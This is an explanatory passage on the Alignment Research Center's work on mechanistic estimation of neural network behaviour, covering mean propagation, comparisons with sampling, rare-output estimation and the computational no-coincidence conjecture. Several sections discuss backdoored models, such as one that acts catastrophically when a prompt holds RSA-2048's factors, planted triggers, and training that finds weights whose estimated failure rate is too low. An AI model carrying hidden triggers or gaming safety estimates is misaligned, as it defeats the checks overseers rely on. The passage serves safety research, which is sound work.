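Christiano and colleagues argue that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it uses the same argument to estimate the difference between the true value and its original estimate, the result should be zero, because the original estimate should already include any correction the argument supports.

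### The matching sampling principle

The center calls an estimate mechanistic if it is derived from the network's structure rather than from a sample of its outputs. The term has no formal definition, but *Competing with sampling* illustrates it with an example. An estimator is given an argument that a network's average output is 0, then runs the network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should keep the estimate of 0 for the other inputs and return 100/2^n, unless it is also given an argument that they behave like those 100.

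The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. If we average the outputs of 1/ε^2 random runs, the expected squared error is ε^2 times the variance of the output. According to the first version of the principle, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that achieves this error in about the same time as sampling, provided it receives a suitable explanation of the weights. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and no human has to understand it.

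This version fails because the explanation can include the average itself. The estimator would then copy the right answer without using the network's structure.

The corrected version gives the network a second input, called the context. The explanation has to be ready before the context is drawn at random, and the estimator then has to estimate the network's average output for that context. Averaged over all contexts, its error has to match that of sampling. A context of 100 bits has 2^100 possible values, so no explanation of reasonable length can list the average output for each one.

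An explanation does not need to account for what happens by chance. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits, only the first ten affect its output, and it happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 settings of those ten. The explanation only has to identify the ten bits. The estimator can then try all 1,024 settings and get the exact average output, while a sampler needs about 10,000 runs to tell 49 per cent from 50.

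Developers would also have to find the explanation. The principle therefore has a stronger version, in which an algorithm can build the explanation alongside training, in time proportional to the training time. If building it took as long as training, producing the model would require twice as much computation, which the center considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

### Mean propagation on a small network

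The simplest of the center's methods, mean propagation, tracks the mean and variance of the units layer by layer. For example, we can use it to estimate the average output of a network with two inputs, x and y, drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(y). The second layer computes the output, ReLU(a − b).

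1. Calculate the mean and variance of the first layer. The mean of a is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and its variance is ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The same holds for b.
2. Combine them. Since a and b are independent, a − b has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682.
3. Assume that a − b also follows a normal distribution. This is the step that makes the result an estimate.
4. Apply the final ReLU. For a normal distribution with mean 0, the average of ReLU is 0.399 times the standard deviation. The standard deviation here is √0.682, or about 0.826, so the estimate is 0.329.

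The exact average is 1/(2√π), or about 0.282, so the estimate is 17 per cent too high. An average over about 117 random runs would typically be equally close. The assumption in step 3 is wrong because x and y are both negative a quarter of the time, which makes a − b exactly zero.

The assumption is much more accurate in a wider network. Suppose the first layer has ten units like a and ten like b, each with its own input, and the second layer adds up the units like a, subtracts the units like b, and divides the result by √10. The variance is still 0.682, so the estimate is still 0.329. But a sum of many independent terms is close to normal, so the true average is now about 0.328 and the error is only about half of one per cent.

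Units in deeper layers often share inputs and therefore vary together. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by also tracking this shared variation for pairs of units. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is an ordinary layered network like the ReLU networks above.) Versions that need more computation also track statistics of groups of three or four units, which measure how far the joint distribution departs from a normal one. If each layer has n units and the largest groups tracked have K units, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/n^K as n grows.

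Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof assumes random weights and polynomial activation functions, though the experiments used ReLU.

### Random networks and trained ones

The table compares mechanistic estimates with sampling for six networks. The first three rows come from Wu and colleagues, whose networks have random weights and 256 units per layer. The last three come from the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks. These three were trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. "Ten times better" means that sampling needs ten times as much computation as the mechanistic estimate to reach the same mean squared error.

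| Network | Weights | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 2 hidden layers | 196,608 | About 1,000 times better |
| Random, 4 hidden layers | 327,680 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| Random, 8 hidden layers | 589,824 | Worse with groups of four units |
| Trained, list of 2 numbers | 10 | Much better |
| Trained, list of 3 numbers | 32 | Roughly equal |
| Trained, list of 10 numbers | 432 | No competitive estimate yet |

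The comparison counts arithmetic operations. In practice, the methods for random networks often run more slowly than sampling because nobody has optimised their code. Their errors also grow with depth, unlike sampling's.

The network with ten weights only has to pick the smaller of two numbers, x and y. Its weights divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. In four of these, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network compares a multiple of x with a multiple of y, and the multipliers differ by about one part in 2,048. This makes it wrong only in two thin slivers next to the line x = y. The slivers contain 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the accuracy this precisely.

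Checking wedge by wedge becomes infeasible in deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the network with 432 weights, researchers looked for recognisable parts instead. They found that one of its 16 hidden units approximately stores the largest number so far, and that others store the largest number with one item left out. They used this pattern to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But most of the other 11 hidden units have denser connections that the researchers could not interpret, and they have no estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competes with sampling.

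Researchers can therefore beat sampling on a random network with 327,680 weights but not on a trained one with 432. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes the difficulty to training changing which statistics matter. In a wide random network, the most important departures from a normal distribution involve only small groups of units. Training can make particular statistics of larger groups important, and there are far too many of those to track. The center hopes that an explanation built during training will identify which ones to track.

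### Estimating rare outputs

Mechanistic estimates have a larger advantage for rare outputs. If an event is much rarer than one in n, sampling with n runs usually finds no cases and gives an estimate of zero. That estimate is very accurate in absolute terms, which *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates with a lock that opens on only one combination. But it doesn't help anyone who needs to know whether the probability is one in a million or one in a trillion. For that purpose, the error relative to the true probability matters more.

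Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the last ReLU in their random networks with a threshold that outputs 1 only if its input is above 3. The networks had three ReLU layers, followed by the threshold layer, with 256 units each. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. It beat all the alternatives they tried for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million. By the 3/n rule, 5,695 clean runs would bound the probability only at about one in 1,900.

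For trained language models, the evidence is weaker. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center describes earlier work on small models. Methods that used the models' internal activity beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, samples from a distribution that favours them, and weights each sample to correct for the change. If every input that triggers the output is 1,000 times more common in the new distribution than in the original, each hit counts as a thousandth of a hit.

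This works only if the search can find such inputs. *Competing with sampling* mentions a model that behaves catastrophically when its prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits. Nobody can produce that prompt without factoring the number, so neither random tests nor a search would reveal the problem. A method that analyses the weights could in principle detect that the model checks for the factors.

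### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's programme is based on the idea that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from the center, traces this idea to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in pi, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for one digit to be more common than another.

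The center states the principle as a mathematical conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The conjecture concerns circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits in which no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all possible inputs, about 1,024 of that million would produce an output that also ends in ten zeros. The probability that none would is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445).

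Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input ending in ten zeros always gives an output ending in ten ones. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that every circuit with the property has a polynomial-length explanation that a polynomial-time verifier accepts. It also requires the verifier to reject every explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits, which rules out a verifier that accepts everything.

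The main argument for the conjecture is that the property is too unlikely to arise by chance, so a circuit that has it must have some special structure, which someone could describe. Some apparent coincidences in mathematics have also turned out to have reasons. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this bias, although the proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

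The main argument against the computational no-coincidence conjecture is that it comes close to a claim most complexity theorists reject. If the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short certificate of unsatisfiability. The actual conjecture is weaker because it lets the verifier make mistakes about some circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that a further assumption would strengthen the conjecture, and the replies to that post discuss whether the stronger version would amount to NP = co-NP. The informal notes *refuting NCP* predict that the principle holds for many "squishy", roughly compressible systems but not in general.

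Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The center suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, because those axioms cannot rule out that some circuit has the property purely by chance. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) studies wide random networks as an alternative to reversible circuits, which brings the question closer to the systems developers want to explain.

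The conjecture is compatible with Conway's suspicion that some mathematical truths hold for no reason. If Antihydra runs forever, it does what the random-walk estimate predicts, so there is no coincidence to explain.

Even if the conjecture is true, it is not enough for a safety check. First, it would guarantee only that an explanation exists, and finding one might be infeasible. Second, an accepted explanation does not prove that the circuit has the property. A reversible circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern has a 37 per cent chance of having the property, by the same calculation as before. The center expects a verifier to accept this structure as an explanation, since some of these circuits do have the property and may have no other structure that explains it. The verifier would then also accept the 63 per cent that don't have the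 property.

### What justifies trusting an estimate

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives the best-developed theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Their algorithm gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities as a separate program finds more proofs. One can think of each probability as the price of a contract that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

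Suppose the algorithm kept pricing contracts at 30 cents when each pays $1 if a particular distant digit of pi is a 7. If only a tenth of these contracts paid out, a trader could profit without limit by selling them. The prices therefore have to settle near 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits. The probability of any provable sentence approaches 1. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its probability settles strictly between 0 and 1.

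This gives a precise reason to treat a quantity as random when no efficient method can find a pattern in it. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, over endless sequences of questions, with no limit on how long the prices can take to become good. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. A developer with one network has one question about its failure rate, and may not learn that the estimate was wrong until the network fails.

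An estimator can also be accurate on most questions and still make large errors on a few important ones. Suppose somebody has planted a hidden trigger in one of a million networks, and the estimator assigns each network a failure rate of one in a billion. It could be right about the other 999,999 and badly wrong about the only dangerous one.

Structured systems may depart from randomness in such cases. In the catastrophe detector example, each condition holds so rarely that a sample of feasible size would not show whether the three are independent. A common cause, such as a planted trigger, could make them all hold at once. The random model would then describe the network well on nearly every input, yet underestimate the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of a trillion.

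The center answers that a common cause is part of the network's structure, so a full explanation has to include it. Wu and colleagues expect the estimator to need information about how training or an adversary selected the weights when a network has been trained or deliberately manipulated. The center also doesn't require the estimator to check whether the explanation is true. A developer who produces the explanation during its own training run may have good reason to trust it, but an outside evaluator who receives one from an untrusted developer does not. By contrast, a compact proof gives a valid bound even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

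Training a network to lower its estimated failure rate can make the network safer, but it can also find weights for which the estimate is too low. An estimator that is accurate for typical networks could therefore be inaccurate for the networks that training selects.

Researchers can test an estimator by comparing it with sampling at failure rates high enough to measure. Wu and colleagues checked their estimates of average outputs against 2^34 (about 17 billion) random runs. If an event has a probability of one in a trillion, that many runs would most likely produce no cases. Anyone relying on an estimate at such rates has to assume that the method still works where sampling can't check it.
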